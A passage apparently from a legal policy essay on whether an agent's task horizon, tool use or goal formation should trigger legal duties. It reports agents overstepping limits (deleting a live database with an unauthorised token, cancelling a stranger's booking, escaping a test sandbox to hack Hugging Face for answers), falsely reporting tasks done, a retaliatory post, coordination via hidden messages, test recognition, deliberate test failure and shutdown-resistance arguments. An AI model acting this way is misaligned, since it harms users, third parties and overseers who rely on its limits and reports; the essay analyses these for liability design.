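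The right success rate depends on what the law is trying to prevent. A company deciding whether to let an agent handle customers' records unsupervised should want a rate well above 80%. A regulator worried that a model could break into a server should use a rate of 50% or even lower, because an agent that fails the first time can often try again.

### The 2026 figures and their errors

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

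METR then needed harder tasks, which it added in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

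The trend is more certain than any one model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analysis treated the human completion times. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon of the model in the example could then be anywhere from 3.5 to 18 hours, so even if a statute specified 50% success, no one could say with confidence whether the model was above or below 4 hours.

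Small choices about which tasks to include also affect the estimate. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. If a legal duty applied above a 10-hour horizon, an improvement on easy tasks could therefore move a model below the threshold.

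Companies now have reason to want their models to show a long planning horizon, since it impresses customers and investors. If duties depended on the length of that horizon, some companies would want a short one, and making a model fail a test is much easier than making it pass.

### Why a long horizon is not autonomy

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can act on its own. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, add that the horizon does not show how long anyone can safely leave an agent unattended. They would separately consider what an agent has authority to change, whether its objectives and credentials persist between sessions, and how directly it affects the outside world. For example, a model with a week-long horizon can do very little damage if it has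 no tools.

Boddy and Joseph (2025) argue in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* that agent benchmarks, including METR's, mix up how intelligent a system is with how independently it operates. Under this distinction, the task horizon measures capability rather than autonomy.

METR's time horizon also measures capability at a particular kind of work. Its tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that software can check. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 features, such as a novel situation or a need to coordinate with others in real time. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and each extra point reduced the success rate by about 8 percentage points. They thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A negotiation with strangers over a speaking slot, which they did not score, would surely be well above 3.

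The newer models still have this weakness. In its November tests, METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

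A statute would also have to specify whose working time determines the length of a task. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. A four-hour task for a contractor might therefore take a maintainer between 13 and 48 minutes. METR uses people who are new to the code, which is reasonable for comparing models, but a company's lawyers would argue for using the maintainer's time.

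Equal multiples of task length also don't correspond to equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If a law set tiers at, say, 1, 10 and 100 hours, the steps between them might represent very different gains in ability.

### The proposal to ban long-term planning agents

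In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose much stronger rules than a duty to test. They argue that governments should prohibit developers from building "sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent pursuing a distant goal will usually do better if it keeps its access and nobody switches it off. It therefore has a reason to deceive people and resist their control, even if its goal is harmless. Researchers had mostly discussed this problem in agents trained by reward (reinforcement learning), but Cohen and colleagues think it applies to long-term planners generally.

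They then argue that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) explains that a capable enough agent might recognise a test and behave well until its release. If passing a test doesn't show that an agent is safe, a regulator has to intervene before the agent is built.

That creates a practical problem, because the regulator needs some way to identify a dangerous planner that nobody has built. Cohen and colleagues would count a system as dangerously capable if its developer used enough resources in training that it *might* have the dangerous abilities. Osogami points out that the only specific measure they suggest is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and that they give no figure. (Some existing laws do set one.)

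Osogami objects that much of an agent's planning ability now comes from computation at the time of use, for example when it searches through many possible plans before acting. A limit on training would not cover this. Computation during use is also hard to measure, because agents can reuse stored results or share the work with other agents.

The phrase "sufficiently capable" is a bigger problem. Companies already sell models that can do a week of software work, and the proposal leaves unclear whether they qualify. METR's horizon cannot settle this, because it measures success at tasks and not a tendency to deceive. The incentive argument also assumes an agent that keeps a goal over a long period, which is separate from being good at planning.

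The claim about testing seems right for an agent that hides its intentions, but most failures in this area are more mundane. A test can catch an agent that ignores a spending limit because it misread its instructions. The argument does undermine a developer's defence that it tested its model and found no problem. Courts should give less weight to a clean test result when the model is better at planning.

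### What a longer plan changes in a lawsuit

A longer plan usually puts more unreviewed decisions between the instruction and the harm. If an agent gets each decision acceptably right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get through 10 decisions without a mistake about 90% of the time, but 200 only about 13%. This calculation overstates the problem because agents can notice and correct their errors. Kwa and colleagues found that newer models were much better at this, but correction does not help once an agent has sent the money or deleted the file.

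The task horizon is a poor guide to how many decisions an agent makes. METR notes that agents often take fewer actions than people, for instance by writing a program in one go where a person would build it up gradually. If lawmakers are concerned about unreviewed decisions, they should require that those decisions be counted from the agent's logs.

Planning ability matters more for foreseeability. In IMDA's hypothetical, Alice asked for something that would have taken her a few minutes, and the assistant turned it into a break-in that might take a skilled intruder hours or days. She could not have predicted this from the length of the task she assigned, because the break-in depended on how long a task the model could carry out, which she had no way of knowing.

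A court could more easily call the break-in foreseeable if the developer's tests had shown that the model could complete long hacking tasks and sometimes went beyond its instructions. If the developer shared those results with Company Y, Y could have foreseen the danger too.

When liability depends on what a developer knew, developers have a reason not to test their models, because testing creates evidence that they knew about a risk and without it they can claim they didn't. A statutory duty to test removes that advantage, which is probably the best legal argument for having one.

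### Testing by developers and run limits for deployers

Planning ability therefore supports a testing duty on model developers, with the task horizon as a rough screen for which developers have to test. The screen should use the 50% horizon and the upper end of the error range, because wrongly including a model imposes only a modest burden. METR says its own evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. At the current rate of doubling, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so any fixed threshold would soon cover every leading model. That would be a serious flaw in a ban, but it matters much less for a testing duty, which can reasonably apply to every leading model, as crash tests do to every new car.

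Tests should examine what an agent does during a long task, including whether it stays within its permissions and stops when it should. Boddy and Joseph would require tests of whether a system remains controllable under adversarial conditions. Researchers can also test planning more directly than METR does. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a simulated startup for a year, with untrustworthy clients and a growing payroll, so that early mistakes became expensive later. Only three consistently finished with more than their starting $200,000.

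Outside evaluators already do some of this work voluntarily. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. A legal duty would need firmer guarantees of independence and would have to cover system providers' finished agents as well as the models inside them.

Limits on how long an agent may run suit deployers better, because they know the job. Osogami proposes a limit on consecutive autonomous actions. In the simplest version, an agent may take, say, 50 actions if experience shows that sequences of up to 49 carry very little risk, and the limit rises as evidence accumulates.

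A limit on how many actions an agent can take without human approval assumes that developers can identify harmful actions in advance and exclude them, so that each remaining action is harmless by itself. That is doubtful for an agent that can release code or send messages. A company could also avoid the limit by restarting the agent or splitting the job between several agents. And if the agent only asks someone to click "continue" every 50 actions, that person will probably click without reviewing the work.

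A limit works better as a budget of actions that is sized for the job and stops the agent safely when the budget runs out. Booking a class might normally take 30 actions. Breaking into a cloud company would probably take many more, so a budget of 50 could have halted Alice's assistant partway through, even if nobody had predicted a break-in. A software company could set a larger budget for its bug-fixing agent and still require approval for every release. But a budget would not have helped Heyneman, because promising 24,000 francs takes only one message.

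## Self-directed tool use as a trigger for duties

Some of the worst things an agent can do take only one step. The damage it can do in that step depends on its tools, so tool use is another possible trigger for duties.

### How an agent calls a tool

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a request in a set format that names a tool and supplies the details, such as the address and message for an email. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then writes another request or stops. Some agents operate a computer as a person would. IMDA explains that the model in such an agent interprets a screenshot and chooses an action, such as a click at certain coordinates, and the tool provider's software carries it out.

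A tool call depends on three choices. Tool providers decide which tools exist and what each can do. The system provider, the deployer and sometimes the user decide which tools an agent can reach, by connecting accounts, sharing passwords and changing settings. The model then selects a tool during the task, and only this last choice is self-directed tool use. No person makes that choice directly, though the model developer's training and the system provider's instructions influence it.

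Agents can acquire tools and access that nobody chose to give them. An agent that can run code can write its own tools, and one that can read files may find a password to a system that nobody meant to connect it to.

Self-directed tool use would be far too broad a trigger for duties, because it would cover a research assistant that picks between two search engines and can hardly hurt anyone. What a tool can change matters more than whether the agent chose it.

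| Consequence | Example | Likely cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Searching a ticket website | Usually small, though the agent may come across private data or hidden instructions |
| Reversible change | Editing a file when the system keeps earlier versions | The time it takes to restore the file |
| Irreversible change | Sending cryptocurrency | The whole amount |
| Commitment to an outsider | Accepting a sponsorship by email | A debt, or a dispute over whether there is one |

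These categories describe actions, and one tool may fall into several of them. An agent can use an email tool to ask a harmless question or to promise 24,000 francs, and it can use a web browser to do everything in the table. Combinations of tools also matter, because an agent that can read private files can leak them only if it also has a way to send them out, such as email.

### Measuring what an agent can reach

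Evaluators can assess an agent's access by reading its code without running it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. They scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two concern its impact: the actions it can take and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: how the agents' interactions are organised, when they consult a human, and whether anyone can see what they are doing. For actions, an application that can only converse scores lower, one with a fixed set of tools scores in the middle, and one that can run any code scores higher.

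Three researchers scored ten applications, and eight received the highest score for actions. The researchers' overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on actions was only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks. This is a problem for a legal trigger based on tool access, because two experts could read the same code and disagree about what the agent can do.

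Inspecting an agent's code requires few resources and avoids the risk of harm from running the agent. But it can't show how the agent will behave in unfamiliar conditions, and it may not reveal which passwords are stored on a customer's computer. It would work better as an initial screen. If the code lets the agent run anything, the provider could have to show what stops the agent from doing damage.

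Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 publicly available tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of published tool bundles that can make payments grew from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026.

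Downloads are only a rough guide to use. The study counted each installation of a bundle as one use of every tool in it, and its data did not show whether an agent then called any of them. Its categories also reveal little about general-purpose tools such as browsers, which made up about half of downloads by the end of the study period. Stein points out that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear risk profile, while a browser can download either a file the user needs or malware.

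The study did not measure reversibility, which Stein leaves to future work. Regulators therefore have no broad count of how many tools can take irreversible actions. Anthropic found that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls were irreversible, but that figure covers only one company, and even a small share can include very damaging actions.

### The deleted database

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

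The fullest account comes from Crane, the founder of PocketOS, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion required an access token, which works like a password, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Its single request erased the live data in nine seconds and made the backups stored with it unavailable.

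PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains, and nobody had given it to the agent for this job. Crane says Railway never warned users how powerful its tokens were and offered no way to restrict them. Responding for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says narrower tokens did exist, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the job needed.

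The most important missing limit was a delay before deletions became permanent. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested through its API took effect at once. The same action can therefore be reversible or irreversible depending on how the agent requests it. Railway knew about this difference, since one of its employees explained it in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), to another customer, whose data had disappeared on 13 April.

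Cursor's standing instructions also told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, but the agent did so anyway. It later wrote a "confession" listing the rules it had broken, though a model's account of its reasons is weak evidence of why it acted.

PocketOS and its customers bore the loss. When people arrived on Saturday to collect cars, the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to its API. Even if the data had been lost for good, the EU's Product Liability Directive would not have covered any of these companies.

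### The gym waiting list

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man called Andrew who used an agent to book gym classes. The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal assistant, and according to Willison (2026) it used Opus 4.6. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes ABC's account. The agent found a way to book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, then asked whether it could move him to the top. The agent tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the top.

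Andrew had let the agent make bookings for him, but he could not authorize it to cancel other people's places because he had no right to do so himself. The flaw was in the gym's booking system, which did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation had made it. A human customer could also have exploited it, so this was an ordinary security failing that had little to do with AI.

A stranger lost their place in a queue. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it (ASD (2026)). The harm was trivial, but the same events could cause serious harm if the waiting list were for surgery.

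Andrew only asked whether it was possible to remove someone from the waiting list, and the agent found out by removing a real person. A human assistant would probably have understood that his question was not permission to do it.

### Agents with unrestricted tools

News reports contain little information about how agents behave with very broad access. The laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues gives a closer view because its agents, which also ran on OpenClaw, had no restrictions on their tools. The researchers kept them on isolated virtual machines.

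They documented eleven cases of harm or failure. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions on their own systems and used computing resources without limit. One agent tried to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program without properly checking that the information was gone. Denying an agent a precise tool may therefore do little for safety if it still has a much blunter one.

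In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. This weakens the protection from an undo period, because someone who wrongly believes that an agent has made a backup may not discover the mistake until the 48 hours are over.

Shapira and colleagues distinguish between an agent's owner, who controls its tools and settings, and the company that supplies the model and shapes its behaviour through training. Both contributed to these failures. If an owner gives an agent an unrestricted command line and lets strangers email it, those strangers gain indirect access to the command line. But the model should also be able to tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's. The study leaves open how the law should divide responsibility between the owner and the company.

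Some attempts to cause harm failed. One agent, for example, refused to help fake the sender of an email. The researchers were trying to break the agents and had no comparison group with restricted tools. The study therefore shows that these harms can happen, but not how often they would happen in normal use or how many tighter permissions would prevent.

### Dividing responsibility for tool use

A deployer should be responsible for the access it grants, because it knows what the job requires and which of its systems are important. It should give an agent only the access needed for the job and keep other credentials out of the agent's reach. PocketOS did not do this, although its mistake is easier to excuse if Railway's process hid how much the token could do.

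System providers should be responsible for unsafe defaults, since many customers will never change them. Crane says Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions, which would strengthen a claim that the product fell short of its promises. Tool providers should also be responsible for their unsafe defaults. Railway set the default that made deletion immediate, and was able to change it within days.

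Model developers should be responsible for a model's tendency to exceed the access it was granted. Stein observes that the model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, while its tools determine whether this leads to harmful actions. Developers should therefore test how often a model that lacks access looks for credentials nobody gave it, and tell system providers the results.

Two incidents involving Opus 4.6 do not establish such a tendency, because they do not show how many similar jobs it completed without trouble. They also do not show that the model had adopted its own aims, since in both cases it was still trying to do what its user wanted.

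"Exceeding access" has to mean going beyond what somebody authorised, even if a computer accepts the request. Railway's system and the gym's both accepted the agents' requests. If that counted as permission, neither agent would have exceeded its access, and a developer could excuse almost any intrusion by pointing to the victim's poor security.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, would put more of the burden on developers. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Lior says the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy a model should share it if their choices contribute to the harm. This would give victims an obvious defendant with money. However, an undo period at Railway or a proper check at the gym would have prevented most of the harm at little cost, whichever model the agent used,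 so the companies that can make those fixes need a reason to do so.

EU law already counts access to tools as one factor in deciding which AI models face extra duties. For agents, duties still seem better tied to irreversible actions taken without approval than to an overall grade, provided they also cover actions that bind or harm an outsider. A company could avoid some of these duties by making its agent's actions reversible, which would be good because an undo period protects people even if nobody was watching when the agent acted. An undo period would help less with promises, since deleting an email does not cancel a commitment made in it.

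### A user who switches on every permission

A consumer might give an assistant access to her email, files, browser and bank card, and approve every permission it requests. If responsibility depended only on who granted access, she would be liable for everything the assistant did.

That would be too harsh. IMDA's group suggested judging users of general-purpose agents by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do. Such a person could expect an assistant with access to her email to send a badly worded message, but not to find a security flaw in a gym's website. As with Alice, her approval should not defeat a stranger's claim.

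If an assistant deletes a user's own photographs, who bears the loss should depend on how she gave permission. She should bear most of it if the provider had permanent deletion off by default and she turned it on after a clear, separate warning. The provider should bear more of it if a single "allow all" button covered deletion along with everything else, because it could have let her approve everything else at once and still required confirmation before the assistant permanently deleted anything.

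A software company has less excuse. Claude Code's setting for skipping permission checks has the word "dangerously" in its name. An engineer who uses it on a computer that holds passwords to live systems has ignored an obvious warning, and the engineer's employer should normally compensate any customers harmed as a result. The employer might recover part of the money from the model developer if the developer knew, but did not disclose, that its model often searched for unused passwords.

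An OpenClaw agent may have very broad permissions that its user never switched on. Shapira and colleagues note that, by default, an agent running on a personal computer can reach all the files, credentials and services on it. A court should therefore look at what the user changed, as well as what the agent could reach. But OpenClaw is free, open-source software, so there may be no company to hold responsible for an unsafe default. In that case, the loss may stay with the user or a third party who was harmed, unless the model developer or the operator of the affected website was also at fault.

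## Goal formation as a trigger for duties

The agents in the PocketOS and gym incidents were still working on their users' tasks. An agent that pursues something nobody asked for seems more alarming, so a legislator might reserve the heaviest duties for agents that form their own goals. However, "forming its own goals" can mean several things, and the most common is harmless.

### Subgoals, unprompted tasks and lasting aims

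A subgoal is a step an agent chooses to complete a task someone gave it. For example, Heyneman asked his agent for a speaking slot, and it decided to look for people connected with Davos and text them. Every agent that plans sets subgoals constantly, so a duty triggered by setting one would apply to every agent on the market.

An unprompted task is one the agent starts without being asked. Such tasks can be hard to identify because the agent may be acting on an earlier instruction. Yao notes that OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule and keep a memory between sessions. An agent that answers an email at 3 a.m. had no prompt that night, but its owner may have told it weeks earlier to deal with the mail. The task is unprompted only if no standing instruction covers it. A few cases of unprompted tasks have been reported from 2026, but in the laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues, people still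 initiated most of what the agents did.

A lasting aim is one that nobody gave the agent and that it carries from one job to the next or keeps after its instructions change. An agent that tried to avoid being switched off, whatever its task, would have one. People who worry about AI with goals of its own usually mean aims of this kind. The evidence for them is much thinner, partly because a lasting aim is hard to tell apart from a bad habit the model picked up in training.

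### The maintainer and the mining agent

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he turned down a small performance fix from an AI agent. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him (Willison 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). The post said he had decided that AI agents were not welcome as contributors, and accused him of "gatekeeping" (404 Media, *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*). The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder, he apologised, said he had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand, and called the project a "social experiment" in whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without human help.

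It is unclear whether the agent formed a new goal. The operator had told it to blog about its work, so the post might have been part of the job. The post might also have served a subgoal of pressuring Shambaugh into accepting the code, or a separate goal of getting back at him.

The operator's responsibility hardly depends on the answer. Yao would ask how much autonomy he knowingly granted and whether he ignored warning signs, and would hold the companies behind the agent primarily liable if their system let it publish damaging claims with no review. The operator can't get far by saying that he was not supervising, because the lack of supervision was the experiment. (Shambaugh would have a different difficulty if he sued. American libel law requires a false statement of fact, and "gatekeeping" looks more like an opinion.)

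IMDA also mentions an Alibaba agent that began diverting graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, to mine cryptocurrency. The mining alone does not show that the agent had an aim of its own, because money and computing power are useful for almost any task. Again, who pays does not depend on the agent's aim. A company whose agent mines on the company's own chips bears the loss, and one that rents chips will normally owe the cloud provider for the time used. The company could try to recover the money from whoever built the agent, and that dispute would be about why the agent could start such a job without approval.

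### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was much more serious. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. The models escaped a test environment that should have been isolated and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal, which would make the break-in an extreme subgoal.

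OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published five weeks later, complicates this. Agents that should have worked separately had found a way to leave messages for one another. Some stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. They also adopted goals from each other. One agent hesitated because nobody had authorised it to attack a real company, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Other agents saw what was happening and refused to join in.

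OpenAI trained the models and designed and ran the test, so it was model developer, system provider and deployer at once, with no user to share the blame. The warnings it missed also count against it. An internal team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion.

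The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that the test environment was isolated. OpenAI says it had tested the environment and that the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. That is a fair answer about the isolation, but not about the alarm in June.

In November California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that developing such models without the necessary safeguards endangers the public and is therefore a "public nuisance" under state law, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. That theory does not require proof that a model had goals of its own. Hugging Face would not need such proof for a negligence claim either, since it could argue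 that OpenAI ran a dangerous test carelessly. Negligence also does not require malicious intent, which Hugging Face's chief executive has said he believes OpenAI did not have (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

The model that did most of the damage was for internal research, and OpenAI never planned to release it. A duty that began only when a company sold or released its model would not have applied at any point in the episode.

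### Measuring how an agent holds its goals

A law that used goal formation as its trigger would need some way to measure it. Boddy and Joseph suggest three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, for example by favouring one kind of solution whatever the job requires.
- Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification.
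- Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles, changing its methods but not the goal.

They would measure these inside the model. As a language model works, it passes long lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. A linear probe is a simple formula, trained on examples, that reads a property off those numbers. In 2024 Chen and colleagues used probes to find a chatbot's internal guesses about its user, such as the user's age and education, and to change them. Boddy and Joseph want to do the same for the three dimensions. For each one, a probe would read the current level, and another would supply a direction, v, in which to push the activations, h:

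h ← h + αv

The number α sets how hard to push. Software would adjust α until the reading reached a chosen target between −1 and 1, so the target would work like a slider.

Regulators could then set different limits for different fields. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, for reliability, while a research assistant could have more independence. Insurers could charge more for higher readings. Governments could also ban the development or use of any system above a set ceiling.

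All of this is a proposal. Boddy and Joseph report no experiments and say the approach needs empirical validation. Nobody can yet say what a persistence reading of 0.6 would mean, let alone whether such an agent is dangerous.

Even with better probes, none of the three dimensions would record where a goal came from. An agent that persisted in doing exactly what its user asked would score high on persistence, while one that adopted a strange goal and soon dropped it would score low. Also, if the same probe is used to steer the model and to certify that it is under the limit, a good reading may show only that the steering software reached its target.

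The Hugging Face investigation suggests that persistence is worth measuring. The test had 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Agents that could not succeed tried increasingly risky methods when they should have stopped. High persistence therefore looks like a poor setting for critical infrastructure, unless the agent can also recognise when to give up.

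OpenAI then built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it when it faces the same tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI made this measurement itself, after the event, but the size of the effect matters for any legal threshold because the same model could be far above a limit in a laboratory and far below it in a product.

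Researchers can also look for unwanted goals by watching what a model does. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models from Anthropic and OpenAI would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use. The researchers had the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. If a duty depended on such tests, evaluators would need the same access to every company's models, or a developer could benefit from showing less.

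### The type of harm and the manner

Negligence law can deal with much unplanned behaviour without measuring goals, because a defendant has to foresee only the type of harm, not how it happens. A leading case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Post Office workers had left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, a lamp fell down the hole, and an explosion badly burned one of them. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the defendant was liable because anyone could see that a lamp might burn a child.

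The table applies this reasoning to the three incidents and to IMDA's hypothetical, in which Alice's assistant hacks a cloud company to book her a class.

| Case | Type of harm | Unexpected manner | Was the type foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Shambaugh | Damage to someone's reputation | Retaliation over rejected code | Yes, if an agent may publish unread posts |
| Mining agent | Wasted computing | Mining cryptocurrency | Yes, if it controls expensive chips |
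| Hugging Face | Intrusion into another company's systems | Separate agents working together to find test answers | Yes, when testing models' ability to hack |
| Alice's assistant | Financial loss, or a break-in | Hacking to book a class | Depends on the description |

The rule covers most subgoals, because an agent that pursues its goal in a bizarre way usually causes an ordinary kind of harm. It does not settle cases like Alice's, where the result depends on whether a court describes the harm as "financial loss", which Company Y could foresee, or as "a break-in", which it probably could not.

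Courts have no formula for choosing the description. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a lid fell into a vat of molten liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. The eruption came from a chemical reaction nobody knew about. The English Court of Appeal accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as a different matter, and the worker lost. It is hard to see why an unexpected explosion was only a manner of burning in one case and an unexpected eruption was more than that in the other. The more kinds of work an agent can do, the more often the outcome will depend on this uncertain choice of description.

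### Whether unpredictability is itself foreseeable

Some members of IMDA's group replied that everyone now knows agents do unexpected things, so the companies and people who build and use them can foresee this, and they accept the risk when they give an agent more freedom. Yao cites Anat Lior's similar argument that AI systems' failures to do what people intended are foreseeable as a class, even if no particular failure is.

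The argument is right that a developer should not escape liability just because its agent surprised it, but its test for foreseeability is too broad. If knowing that "something might go wrong" were enough, every harm would be foreseeable to everyone, including Alice. Yao accepts that general foreseeability helps establish a duty of care, but points out that it does not determine how to divide fault among several parties. IMDA's group likewise thought foreseeability would remain a problem unless a court could identify a defined type of harm.

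A better approach is to ask what each party had reason to know. By late June OpenAI had seen its agents get round restrictions several times, while Alice had not seen this happen. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and OpenAI's records are probably his best evidence. He also counts the attack as one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), but only incidents that came before the attack help to show that it was foreseeable.

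OpenAI has responded to the lawsuit by saying that California is singling it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it makes it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Axios reports that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed hacks by their own models. Those disclosures cannot show what OpenAI knew in July, but they do mean that no leading developer can call the next such intrusion a surprise. Some harms will still be of a type that nobody could have foreseen, and under negligence law the victim bears those losses.

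### Whether anyone can prove it

Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, has proposed a law about AI that sets its own goals. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from his office, describes federal research grants and a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would develop ways to detect and prevent self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-generated goals in AI systems. As his office describes it, the bill pays for research and places no duty on developers. Funding research before imposing duties seems right, because developers cannot comply with a limit that nobody can measure. It would help to treat the listed traits separately, though, since a court can decide that an agent started a job nobody requested without deciding whether the agent is self-aware.

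Subgoals are easy to prove from an agent's logs, but every agent has them. Unprompted tasks can be proved in some cases. Under Yao's test for autonomous drift, which checks the logs for a link to a human's goal, the agents that looked for answers at Hugging Face were still working on their task, while those that gathered access for the group had probably stopped working on it. But OpenAI needed weeks to publish that distinction even with all the records and help from outside experts, and a victim would start with almost none of those resources.

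One incident is never enough to prove that an agent has a lasting aim. A claimant would have to show that the agent pursued the same thing across unrelated tasks, and then rule out a simpler explanation. OpenAI found that attempts to probe off-limits parts of the system became more common during one of its training runs, and that the training sometimes rewarded them. This could reflect an aim of scoring well by any means, or only a learned habit. A court should not have to decide which, because the developer did the training in either case.

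Goal formation is therefore too hard to prove to be the test for which companies owe duties before release. It could work better as a trigger for a duty to respond. If monitoring shows an agent doing work unrelated to its task, or acting on systems the task does not involve, the company would have to stop it, find out why and tell anyone affected. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under a statute with a similar rule, letting the test continue after the June alarm could have been a breach, and nobody would have had to prove what goal the agents were pursuing. However, a company that does not monitor its agents would never trigger this duty, so the statute would also have to require monitoring.

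## What triggers duties in current laws and bills

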